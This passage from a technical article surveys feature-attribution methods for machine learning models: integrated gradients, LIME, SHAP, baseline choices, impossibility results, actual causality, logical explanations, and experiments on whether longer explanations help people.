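For two of the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the result was a grid of only 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches over the photograph. They discard negative totals because those cells probably belong to other classes, and they found that the maps located objects less well without this step. Discarding negative totals is reasonable for finding a dog in a picture, but the map then omits evidence against the class, so it can't be a complete causal attribution.

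### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, started from a requirement that plain gradients fail. If an input differs from the baseline in only one factor and the output differs too, that factor should get a non-zero score. Their solution was to average the gradient over the whole route from the baseline to the input, so that the average includes the part where the output was still rising:

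φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. For the two example functions, both inputs equal α along the route. The product's slopes are α² and 2α², which average 1/3 and 2/3. The second input scores higher because it is squared, which makes the output more sensitive to it along the route. For the capped sum, both slopes are 1 until α reaches 1/2, when the inputs total 1, and 0 after that, so each averages 1/2.

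Integrated gradients have the sum-to-output property because adding up the gradients along the path from the baseline to the input gives the total change in the model's output. Software approximates this sum by sampling the gradient at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise developers to check the total and add points if it is off. This check catches numerical errors but not a badly chosen baseline, because the property holds for any baseline.

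The straight route is also a choice, and other routes give different scores with the same total. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that it is the only single route that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. The paper gives four new sets of axioms, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods. These results help someone who already accepts the axioms, but they don't show that the scores are what a reader wants to know.

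### Removing inputs and fitting a line

The most direct approach is to remove part of the input and measure how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply. If a ball was still visible, the classifier switched to "tennis ball". This method works for any model you can run, but it needs a separate run for each position of the square.

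Removing either input of the product takes the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1 and the total is 2. Removing either input of the capped sum changes nothing, because the other is enough, so both score 0. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) use a network that computes this capped sum to argue that gradients and single removals can miss important inputs. They are right if the aim is to divide credit for the output, but zero is the correct score for someone who wants to know whether changing one factor alone would change the result.

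*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME deletes random sets of words from a text, or greys out random sets of patches in an image, and runs the model on each altered version. It then fits a weighted sum to the outputs, making versions that resemble the original count more. The weight of each word or patch in that sum is its score.

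The scores depend on how quickly the weighting falls off with distance from the original. If a straight-line fit weights all four on-off combinations of the two inputs equally, each input scores 1/2 for both example functions. As the fit concentrates on versions close to the original, each input's score approaches the score from removing it alone, which is 1 for the product and 0 for the capped sum. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, point out that LIME's weighting is heuristic and that its scores need not add up to the output.

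LIME also deliberately limits the number of factors it lists. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that nobody can be expected to understand a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if they can see every weight. LIME therefore selects a small number, K, of words or image patches before computing the final weights. In one example, a classifier separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, but a short LIME list showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. The short list revealed this fault because those words were among the largest factors. The paper used a constant K and left how to choose it to future work.

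Some causes cannot appear in LIME's list, however long the list is. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The presence or absence of individual patches cannot explain this label, because the tone belongs to the whole picture.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values deal with the capped sum by considering every order in which the inputs could arrive. Each input's score is the average amount by which the output changes when it arrives:

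φᵢ = Σ |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before input i. The product rises from 0 to 1 when the last input is added, while the capped sum does so when the first is added. Each input comes first in half of the orders and last in the other half, so both inputs score 1/2 in both functions.

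Shapley values and integrated gradients can divide the same total differently among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of f = min(x₁, x₂) with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assign the whole total to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the path from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values assign 1/2 to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

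Lundberg and Lee proposed Shapley values as a common standard under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They proved that, among methods that give each input a score and add the scores up, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The scores must total the output, a missing input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination of inputs.

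An exact calculation needs the output for every set of inputs, which means over a million sets for just 20 inputs. SHAP therefore relies on approximations:

- Sampling methods average over randomly chosen orders or sets instead of all of them.
- Kernel SHAP fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived so that the fit produces Shapley values. The fitted sum has to match the output exactly at both the baseline and the actual input.
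- Deep SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, which compares the activity of each unit in a network with its activity on a reference input and passes the differences backwards. Deep SHAP combines Shapley values for small components into estimates for the whole network, which is fast but not exact.

Because DeepLIFT passes differences backwards through the network, its scores can depend on how the network is wired. Sundararajan and colleagues built two networks that give the same output for every input, yet DeepLIFT scored their inputs differently. This dependence makes the scores harder to defend as a list of which inputs caused the output.

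### What takes the place of a missing input

Most models cannot run with an input left blank, so every method that removes inputs must substitute other values. The choice of values often affects the scores as much as the formula does.

Many methods use zero as the baseline, but zero may not mean "nothing". *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a medical model that has learned that low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is zero, integrated gradients with a zero baseline give blood sugar a score of zero because the input equals the baseline, even though that reading would be fatal. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale in an image likewise score zero. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) adds that the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. If a table codes women as 0 and men as 1, a zero baseline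 gives every woman's gender a score of zero, and reversing the codes does the same to men.

For images, the alternative baselines also have problems. A blurred copy gives sharp edges higher scores, because smooth areas hardly change when blurred. Random noise will match some pixels by chance and hide their contribution. Averaging the scores over many baselines reduces such chance effects, but someone still has to choose which baselines to average. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that averaging over individual cases is correct for one common version of Shapley values, and notes that a linear model gives the same scores if the average case is the baseline. The lender can therefore use the average applicant as the baseline. If the model had interactions between factors, this might give different scores from averaging over real applicants.

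A harder dispute is whether the replacement values should depend on the inputs that remain. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ways to choose these values: drawing them at random without regard to the remaining inputs, drawing values that typically accompany those inputs, and generating values from a causal model of the data. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using the second method, which gives conditional Shapley values. But they approximated these by assuming that the inputs are independent, which amounts to using the first.

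Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is correct, rather than the definition, because dropping an input should mean intervening on it without inferring anything from the rest of the record. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show how such inference can mislead. Their model computes y² and ignores x. In their data, almost every record has x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, and one rare record has x = 5 and y = 5. The model outputs 25 for that record, about 22.5 above the average. Knowing either value is enough to identify the record, so conditional Shapley values give x and y 11.25 each.

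Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on real data to predict the progression of diabetes, and the model did not use seven of the ten features. Conditional Shapley values gave those seven non-zero scores, while Shapley values with a fixed baseline gave them zero. Conditional scores could therefore badly mislead an auditor checking whether a lender's model uses region. If region correlates with missed payments, it might get a score even if the model never uses it.

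One argument for the conditional version is that replacing inputs independently can create combinations unlike anything in the training data, which Sundararajan and colleagues suspect could distort the scores. Conditional values also suit a different question, namely how much an observer can learn about the likely output from a fact about the applicant. But the objection of Janzing and colleagues seems decisive against using them for a complete causal attribution.

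### Why a correct total is not a full account

Sundararajan and colleagues note that the sum-to-output property is useful when the size of the output matters, as with an insurance premium. It also lets people add up the scores of a group of inputs. In one network they studied, which predicted whether a molecule would be active against a biological target, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs contributed −3%.

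But the scores can hide interactions even when their total is correct, as Bordt and von Luxburg proved for Shapley values. Each input scores 1/2 in both example functions, although removing one input reduces the product to zero but leaves the capped sum unchanged.

The difference lies in the interaction. With each input either present or absent, the outputs break down as follows:

| Part of the output | Product | Capped sum |
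|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ alone | 0 | 1 |
| Adjustment when both are present | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley value of each input | 0 + 1/2 | 1 − 1/2 |

Shapley values split the adjustment equally between the two factors and add each half to that factor's score. Integrated gradients also include the adjustment in the factors' scores, but they divided the product's output into 1/3 and 2/3. Attribution represents any function as a sum of separate effects, which Sundararajan and Najmi call "a kind of forced linearization". Sundararajan, Taly and Yan say that their work does not address interactions or the network's logic.

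Suppose two problems on a refused application each contributed half of the shortfall. Fixing one would remove the whole shortfall if the problems combine like the product, but would achieve nothing if they combine like the capped sum. The applicant would see the same list in both cases, even though it names every input and has the right total.

### From scores to a picture or a short list

A designer also has to decide how to display the scores. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, so a gradient method gives each pixel three scores. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value, while *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* adds the three scores and takes the absolute value of the sum. A pixel that scores +3 for red, −3 for green and 0 for blue gets 3 under the first rule and 0 under the second.

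Taking absolute values discards the direction of each effect. Smilkov and colleagues found that this produced clearer maps for photographs, where a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one can have gradients of opposite sign. In other cases the sign is informative. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the edges of lesions had positive scores and their interiors had negative ones, which suggested that the network focused on the boundaries. With absolute values, both would have looked like support for the diagnosis.

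A few pixels often have far larger scores than the rest, and Smilkov and colleagues warn that without an adjustment the map may come out almost entirely black. They cap the scores at the 99th percentile, which reveals the weaker pixels but makes the top 1% look equal. Multiplying the scores by the image gives a sharper map, but some of that sharpness may come from the image itself, since its edges can appear in the map even where the scores have none. Multiplying also turns any pixel with a value of zero black, however important it was.

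Tables raise similar problems. The refused applicant's three largest factors by absolute size are missed payments (−14), debt ratio (−9) and income (+6). They total −17, close to the full −18, so the list looks nearly complete, but only because the five omitted scores almost cancel out. The omitted factors include account age and recent enquiries, so the list doesn't show the three-factor route to approval.

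Many tools also turn explanations of single cases into a ranking for the whole model by averaging the absolute value of each feature's scores over the training data. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2022) describes this practice and calls the rankings makeshift, because the underlying methods were never meant to give a global view. A feature that adds five points for half of all applicants and subtracts five for the rest would get the same importance as one that subtracts five for everybody.

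### Which methods remain in use

For images, the older methods are still common. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) describes plain gradients and integrated gradients as especially popular because they are simple and need little computation. Its experiments use a zero baseline. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compares ten saliency methods on four model architectures and three data sets, and lists Grad-CAM and integrated gradients among the popular ones.

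Elisha and colleagues complain that most saliency maps address only "Why husky?", when people often want to know "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" A developer can get a map for that contrast by applying integrated gradients to the husky score minus the shih-tzu score, because the gradient of a difference equals the difference of the gradients.

Shapley values remain a standard tool for tabular data. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard in Shapley-based explanations, despite the objection that it can credit inputs the model ignores. Anyone reading a SHAP chart therefore needs to know which version produced it.

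Language models are harder to analyze with these methods because they produce many outputs in a row. For a translation system, Sundararajan and colleagues scored the input words separately for each output word and found, for example, that the German "morgen" depended mostly on the English "morning". For a 500-word prompt and a 200-word answer, this approach would produce 100,000 scores, not counting the influence of earlier words in the answer on later ones. Some research still uses removal methods, such as the 2026 work on prompt sensitivity and interactions, which masks parts of the input and compares the model's outputs. All of these methods score the words of a text, whereas attribution graphs trace influence between a language model's internal parts.

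## Proofs and computer tests of whether the scores report causes

Scores that are not faithful to a model cannot help anyone understand it. Faithfulness concerns only the model, so researchers can study it with proofs and computer experiments, without human readers. The results are discouraging for the most popular methods, partly because people use the scores for purposes that the formulas don't cover.

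### A correct total says little about nearby changes

People often use feature attributions to work out what would happen if one input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which researchers computed Shapley values for the eligibility rules of cancer trials. They concluded that rules with values close to zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, which compares survival between groups of patients.

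Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such inferences are unreliable for any method that has both the sum-to-output property and linearity, as SHAP and integrated gradients do. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each factor, each factor gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants only by how many credit cards they hold. The average score is 50, and an applicant with four cards scores 65. The sum-to-output property fixes the contribution of the cards at +15, however the model scores people with other numbers of cards. A fifth card might raise the applicant's score to 70 in one model and lower it to 60 in another. Both models can have the same average, because the scores of people with no cards or ten cards can offset the difference. So the applicant can't tell from the +15 whether to get another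 card.

The theorem extends this to any factor and any two ways the output might respond to small changes in it, such as rising or falling. Imagine someone who sees only the attribution scores and has to say which response the model has. Specificity is the chance of recognising the first response correctly, and sensitivity is the chance of recognising the second, each measured on the model where this person does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

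sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Flipping a coin achieves exactly 1, so the scores guarantee nothing better than guessing.

The proof assumes that the baseline includes some cases outside the range of small changes, which is almost always true. It also assumes that the possible models are varied enough to combine any local response with simple behaviour elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks meet this second condition, but linear models do not. For example, anyone who knows that the lender's eight-factor model is linear can divide the −14 for two extra missed payments by two to find the effect of each one.

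Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical cases, because a worst-case theorem might have little bearing on the models people actually train. For a family of simple curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution, they prove that the score has the wrong sign for the slope at x = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time, given a suitable baseline. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, five tabular and three image-based. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution scores predicted the direction in which the output changed, and whether they identified which features the output was most sensitive to.

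SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, as expected of methods that measure local effects. No method clearly beat guessing on images, but this was a hard test because each feature was a single pixel, which usually has very little effect on its own.

The +15 is still a correct measure of how far the applicant is from the average, but it doesn't show what a fifth card would do. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend settling on the question first and then running the model on changed inputs to answer it. This can take many runs. They estimate that about 20,000 would detect a model's sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark over 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the model's output cannot change too abruptly.

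### When a score points to the wrong factor

Other critics argue that Shapley values can mislead even about the individual prediction being explained. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, I. Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues (2020) gave simple models whose Shapley values conflict with human intuition, and argued that repairing the method makes it more complicated. In *On the failings of Shapley values for explainability*, Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva (2024) argued that the values can misidentify which features matter to a prediction.

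A model with two yes-or-no factors is enough to produce this kind of error:

| Factor A | Factor B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 0 |
| No | No | 4 |

If the four cases are equally common, the average output is 1.5. When both factors are "yes", changing B would leave the output at 1, while changing A would lower it to 0. So A is a cause of this output and B is not.

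The Shapley values are the reverse, with the entire score going to B, the factor that made no difference. When A is added first, the expected output falls from 1.5 to 1, and adding B then changes nothing. When B is added first, the expected output falls from 1.5 to 0.5, and adding A then raises it to 1. A's two effects, −0.5 and +0.5, average zero, while B's effects, 0 and −1, average −0.5.

One reply from defenders of Shapley values is that some counterexamples disappear with a better rule for replacing missing inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi's fixed baseline gave no credit to the features that their diabetes model ignored. A fixed baseline does not resolve the counterexample here, because this model does use B in other cases. With "no" for both factors as the baseline, A scores −1 and B scores −2.

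A better reply is that −0.5 is correct for what Shapley values measure, which is each factor's share of the output's distance from the average. That average includes cases where A is "no" and B matters a great deal. Another reply is to change the quantity being divided. If the Shapley formula divides credit for the output being exactly 1, instead of for its size, A gets 1/2 and B correctly gets 0. These replies successfully defend the formula as a way of dividing a total. But accepting them means accepting the critics' main point that nobody can read a SHAP chart as a list of what caused the output without knowing what total the chart divides and which comparison it makes.

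### Why exact causes are hard to compute

An alternative is to compute the causes directly. The theory of actual causality, developed chiefly by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, defines what caused a particular outcome in a system whose workings are known. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the theory with an imaginary "Old Boys' Club Bank", which rejects every woman and checks only men's credit. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected.

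Changing Alice's gender alone would not have helped, because the bank would then have checked her credit and found it was bad. Changing her credit alone would not have helped either, so a test that changes one factor at a time finds no cause. SHAP assigns equal blame to both factors, even though the bank never looked at Alice's credit. If half of applicants are men and half have good credit, each factor scores −1/8.

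Halpern's definition gets this right because it allows some facts to be held fixed. Alice did not fail a credit check, since she never had one. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender, the bank lends her the money. Changing her credit does not get her the loan, whichever facts we hold fixed. In general, a set of factors is an actual cause if changing them would have changed the outcome, possibly with some other facts held at their actual values, and no smaller set of factors would be enough.

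This verdict depends on the bank's internal steps. A bank that checked credit first, and looked at gender only if the credit was good, would make the same decisions about everyone, but the cause of Alice's rejection would be her credit. So no method that sees only inputs and outputs can tell the two banks apart. Sundararajan and colleagues criticized DeepLIFT because its scores differed between two networks with identical outputs. But someone investigating how the bank treated Alice would want the scores to differ between the two banks.

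The search is difficult because of its size. Each yes-or-no fact can be changed, held fixed or left to respond to the others, so n facts allow 3ⁿ combinations. For 17 facts that is about 129 million, and for 478 it is about 10²²⁸. A general shortcut is unlikely, because Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz proved that checking even one proposed cause is NP-complete when every variable has two possible values (summarised in Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern, 2014, *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*). NP-complete problems are as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. With more than two values per variable, checking a cause belongs to a class that researchers believe is harder still.

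Researchers have since revised the definition of a cause, which changes both how hard causes are to find and what counts as one. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and either match alone would have burned it down. *Complexity Results for Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach* (Eiter and Lukasiewicz, 2003) applies the original definition to this example and finds that each match is a cause by itself. Under Halpern's later version, the cause is the two matches together, because the forest would have survived only if neither had been dropped. Even a perfect search would therefore give a list of causes that depends on a disputed definition.

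Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, present the first method guaranteed to find every actual cause and nothing else, under Halpern's later definition. It starts from the outcome that did not happen and works backwards through the system's equations to find the combinations of values that could have produced it. They show that the method is practical for systems of up to 15 variables, but its running time grows exponentially in the worst case. Fifteen variables might be enough for a small loan model but are far too few for an image classifier.

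Urbaniak and colleagues replace the exhaustive search with random sampling. Their method, Probabilistic Causal Impact, works roughly as follows:

1. Pick at random a set of suspected causes and a set of other facts to hold at their actual values.
2. Run the causal model with the suspects at their actual values and see whether the outcome stays the same.
3. Run it again with the suspects changed and see whether the outcome changes.
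4. Repeat many times. In the version for yes-or-no outcomes, a factor's score reflects how often both things happen when it is among the suspects.

A test of the method used a version of the bank that sometimes breaks its own rules, for example by checking the credit of 20% of women. Alice's gender scored 0.263 and her credit 0.199. When the method held no facts fixed, credit scored higher than gender, at 0.240 to 0.210.

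Credit's score remains surprisingly high. Even at the original bank, which never looked at Alice's credit, the same settings would give credit two thirds of gender's score, because the method also counts cases where both factors are changed together. Testing only one suspected cause at a time would reduce credit's score to zero. Urbaniak and colleagues leave this choice to the user and recommend checking whether the ranking depends on it.

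The sampling method handles more variables than exact search, but the gain is modest. In the benchmark, exact search ran out of time at 17 variables. The sampling method handled somewhere between 73 and 145 within an hour, and still made 85% of attributions correctly at 89. Its main weakness is that it can miss a cause that shows up only when a rare combination of facts stays fixed. It also needs a causal model that can simulate what would have happened otherwise, which few organisations have for their decisions. It may not shorten the list of causes either. On a deployed system for valuing homes, SHAP concentrated its scores on a few variables close to the final output, while the new method spread its scores over the earlier causes.

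### What happens when the right answer is known

Researchers can also test an attribution method by changing a trained network in a way that should change the scores. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained parameters with random ones. A saliency map that barely changes after this cannot reflect what the network learned. Some methods failed this test, though plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues, 2022) found that popular methods often disagree about which features matter most to the same prediction. Disagreement alone does not show which method, if any, is wrong.

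A more demanding test compares networks that have all been trained, but on different evidence. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained image classifiers on 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, in three versions:

- A faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue.
- The watermark appeared on half of each, so it was useless as a clue.
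- No picture had a watermark.

The classifiers in the first group learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. They ranked a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture 92% of the time on similar test pictures, but only 79% of the time when the watermark was no longer a clue. A good attribution method should therefore give the watermark far more weight for these classifiers than for the second group.

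The scores from the five attribution methods, which included integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, barely depended on whether the classifier had learned from useful or useless watermarks. In all three groups of classifiers, pixels in the watermarked area got about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about average importance when it was absent. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, depending on the method, while whether the training watermarks had been useful or useless explained 2% to 3%. The watermark got the most importance in classifiers that had never seen one in training.

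Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods respond mainly to whatever stands out in the picture. As evidence, they reversed the numbers that encode brightness, so that dark pixels have high values. The classifiers performed about as well as before, but for several methods the watermark now lowered the importance of its area instead of raising it. This fits the problem with baselines, since a method that multiplies by the distance from zero will tend to give higher scores to pixels with large values.

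It is less clear that the scores were false. The accuracy of the classifiers trained without watermarks fell from 90% to 85% on the test pictures where most of the dogs had one, so the watermark was affecting their outputs. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier trained with useless watermarks may also need the watermark's pixels to subtract it from the animal behind it. In both cases the watermark could be a cause of the output. The study does undermine the inference from a bright watermark on a saliency map to the conclusion that the model has learned a shortcut, because the map would look much the same whether or not the model needed repair.

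The study tested one kind of network and used each method's default settings. All five methods gave the useful watermark slightly more importance than the useless one, so better settings or other networks might widen the gap.

### Shorter lists with a guarantee

Another way to choose which factors to list is to use logic. A minimal logical explanation is a set of input values that guarantees the model's decision, whatever values the other inputs take. Removing any value from the set would break that guarantee.

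The refused loan applicant shows how this works. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each factor can take only the applicant's value or the average value. Income, job length and savings can then raise the score from 65 to at most 76. The lender refuses anyone below 60, so any set of facts that subtracts at least 17 points guarantees a refusal. There are three minimal sets:

| Facts that guarantee refusal | Points subtracted | Highest possible score |
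|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, debt ratio | 23 | 53 |
| Missed payments, account age | 17 | 59 |
| Missed payments, recent enquiries, region | 17 | 59 |

Several minimal sets can exist because different facts can provide the same guarantee. One minimal set can be larger than another, as the third set shows. A program can find a minimal set by starting with every input and trying to delete each one in turn, keeping only those whose deletion would break the guarantee. The set it finds depends on the order in which it tries them.

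These sets have a firmer link to causes than SHAP scores. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, prove that every set contains at least part of an actual cause if the inputs do not influence each other and some further conditions hold. But a single set is a selected explanation, not a full list. Only the third set includes region, and none of the three includes income.

In *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025) measured how much shorter the logical lists are in practice. They trained models to detect attacks on mobile networks, then used SHAP and a logical method called VoTE-XAI to explain 268 correct alerts from three data sets.

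| Data set | Features available | Features with a positive SHAP score | Features in one minimal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General network traffic | 92 | 20–25 | 6–15 |
| Phone signalling | 478 | 59–90 | 27–41 |
| Session control | 83 | 16–20 | 4–6 |

The comparison somewhat favors the logical method because Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani counted every positive SHAP score, however small, and ignored the negative ones. The SHAP lists are therefore incomplete, and also longer than most tools would display. A list of only the top five scores would be shorter than most of the minimal explanations, but it would not guarantee anything about the alert.

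The two methods also disagreed about which features mattered. One feature, a counter in packets returning from the destination, appeared in 83% to 99% of the minimal explanations for several types of attack, yet its average SHAP score was zero for most of those attack types. SHAP's top-ranked features, however, all appeared in the logical explanations. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani take the mismatch as a sign that SHAP misses important features. They may be right, but the two rankings could differ even if both are correct, because how often a feature appears in minimal explanations is not the same as how much it changes the output.

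VoTE-XAI computed a single minimal explanation in about two thousandths of a second, faster than SHAP. An alert typically had hundreds of minimal explanations, and finding them all took at most nine seconds per alert on the general traffic data but about 17 hours for each type of attack on the phone signalling data. A reader who wanted all of them would also have far more to read than the original table of scores. The guarantee covers only the model's behaviour, so an explanation can be logically correct even when the alert is a false alarm. VoTE-XAI also works only on models made of decision trees, which are much easier to analyse this way than large neural networks.

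Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani value short lists because these should reduce security analysts' mental effort, but no analysts took part, and they leave usability studies to future work. They therefore did not test whether an analyst understands an alert better from 6 features than from 25, or whether 41 is already too many to take in.

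## Experiments that vary how many factors people see

Researchers can test whether a full list helps by showing some people more factors than others and comparing what they can do afterwards. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues did this in four experiments with 3,800 people, preregistering their hypotheses before collecting data. Their results are the best evidence that people can do worse with a full and accurate list than with a short one. Some smaller studies found that longer explanations did little harm or even helped, and much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in the tasks.

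### Apartment prices with two or eight coefficients

Participants estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for, with help from a linear model. They saw eight facts about each apartment, including the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the floor area and the distance to the subway. One version of the model used only two of these facts:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

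The other version kept these three numbers and added a coefficient for each of the remaining six facts. For each version, some participants saw the coefficients (a "clear" model) and others saw only the predictions (a "black box"), which made four groups. A fifth group had no model.

The two-factor and eight-factor formulas gave the same prediction for almost every apartment after rounding to the nearest $100,000. For a 750-square-foot apartment with one bathroom, the two-factor formula gives $840,000 and the eight-factor formula about $769,000, so everyone given a model saw a prediction of $800,000. Differences between the groups therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

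The clear eight-factor display is an exact and complete account of the model. Multiplying each coefficient by the apartment's value for that factor gives the factor's contribution. Unlike the loan table, the display also shows the effect of one more unit of each factor, so a reader can work out the prediction for any apartment. If people do badly with this list, unfaithful scores can't be the reason.

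The first experiment had 1,250 participants. After ten practice apartments, those with a model saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The clear two-factor group guessed the predictions best, as the researchers had expected. The clear eight-factor group, which could see the full formula, guessed them worst on average, less accurately than people who had never seen a formula.

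The clear eight-factor group also deviated most from the model's predictions and made the largest errors in estimating the prices of ordinary apartments. In a second experiment, 750 people saw the same apartments with prices divided by ten, and the clear eight-factor group again did worst on all three measures.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, and they tested the clear eight-factor group against the other three groups combined. The evidence is strong for an effect on how well participants guessed the model's predictions (p < 0.001 in both experiments) and weaker for an effect on how far they strayed from them (p = 0.018 and 0.012). The eight-factor model also subtracted money for each additional room, to offset the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and participants may have taken this for a mistake. This confusing coefficient, rather than the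 number of coefficients, may therefore explain some of the difference between groups, though a complete list has to include confusing coefficients too.

Participants who saw the short, clear list followed the model no more closely than those who had the eight-factor black box, although most would have improved their estimates by copying the model's prediction. In the first experiment they said they were more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but not in the second.

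### The three-bathroom apartment

The last apartment in the first two experiments was invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-factor formula prices it at $1,516,000, but would price it at $816,000 with one bathroom. The model overvalues the apartment because the formula does not adjust the value of extra bathrooms for the number of bedrooms.

People could have spotted this from the clear display, since three bathrooms at $350,000 each account for over a million dollars of the price. Yet in both experiments, people who saw the coefficients corrected the prediction less than people with a black box. They also made larger errors on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with no model estimated that apartment's price better than any group that had one.

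This result concerns whether people saw the model's coefficients at all. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that the number of factors had no strong effect on how well people corrected errors. That first result is therefore evidence against showing a model's workings by default, but only indirect evidence against long lists of factors.

A third experiment, with 1,000 people, changed the order of events. Participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they knew there would be a model, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model:

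weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. People who saw the clear two-factor model and people who saw the black-box eight-factor model gave the advice about the same weight. Seeing coefficients was also no longer a disadvantage on either of the unusual apartments. People who had already priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms had probably noticed the bathrooms.

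The change may also be due to what participants saw while estimating the price. In the first two experiments, their own guess about the model's prediction was still on the screen. Those who understood the two-factor formula would have guessed a high figure for the three-bathroom apartment, and that figure may have pulled their estimates up. In the third experiment, participants saw their own first estimate instead.

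The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, removed the guessing step and used only the two-factor model. For two apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms, half of the participants saw a red message that pointed out the unusual combination and asked them to take it into account. Without the message, people who saw coefficients again corrected the model less than people who did not, but the difference was not significant for either apartment when the message was shown.

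Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the coefficients probably overloaded people with information and kept them from noticing the odd apartment. This is a reasonable inference, but they did not measure attention or mental effort. The display in the fourth experiment had only two coefficients and a constant. If that is too much information, eight coefficients should have made the problem far worse, but the earlier experiments showed little sign of that. Alternatively, seeing the calculation may make a price look justified. The red message would help in that case too, because people would learn from it that something is unusual and that they should adjust for it. Tracking where participants look, or combining the message with the eight-factor model, would help distinguish the two explanations.

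### Fuller explanations of a music recommender

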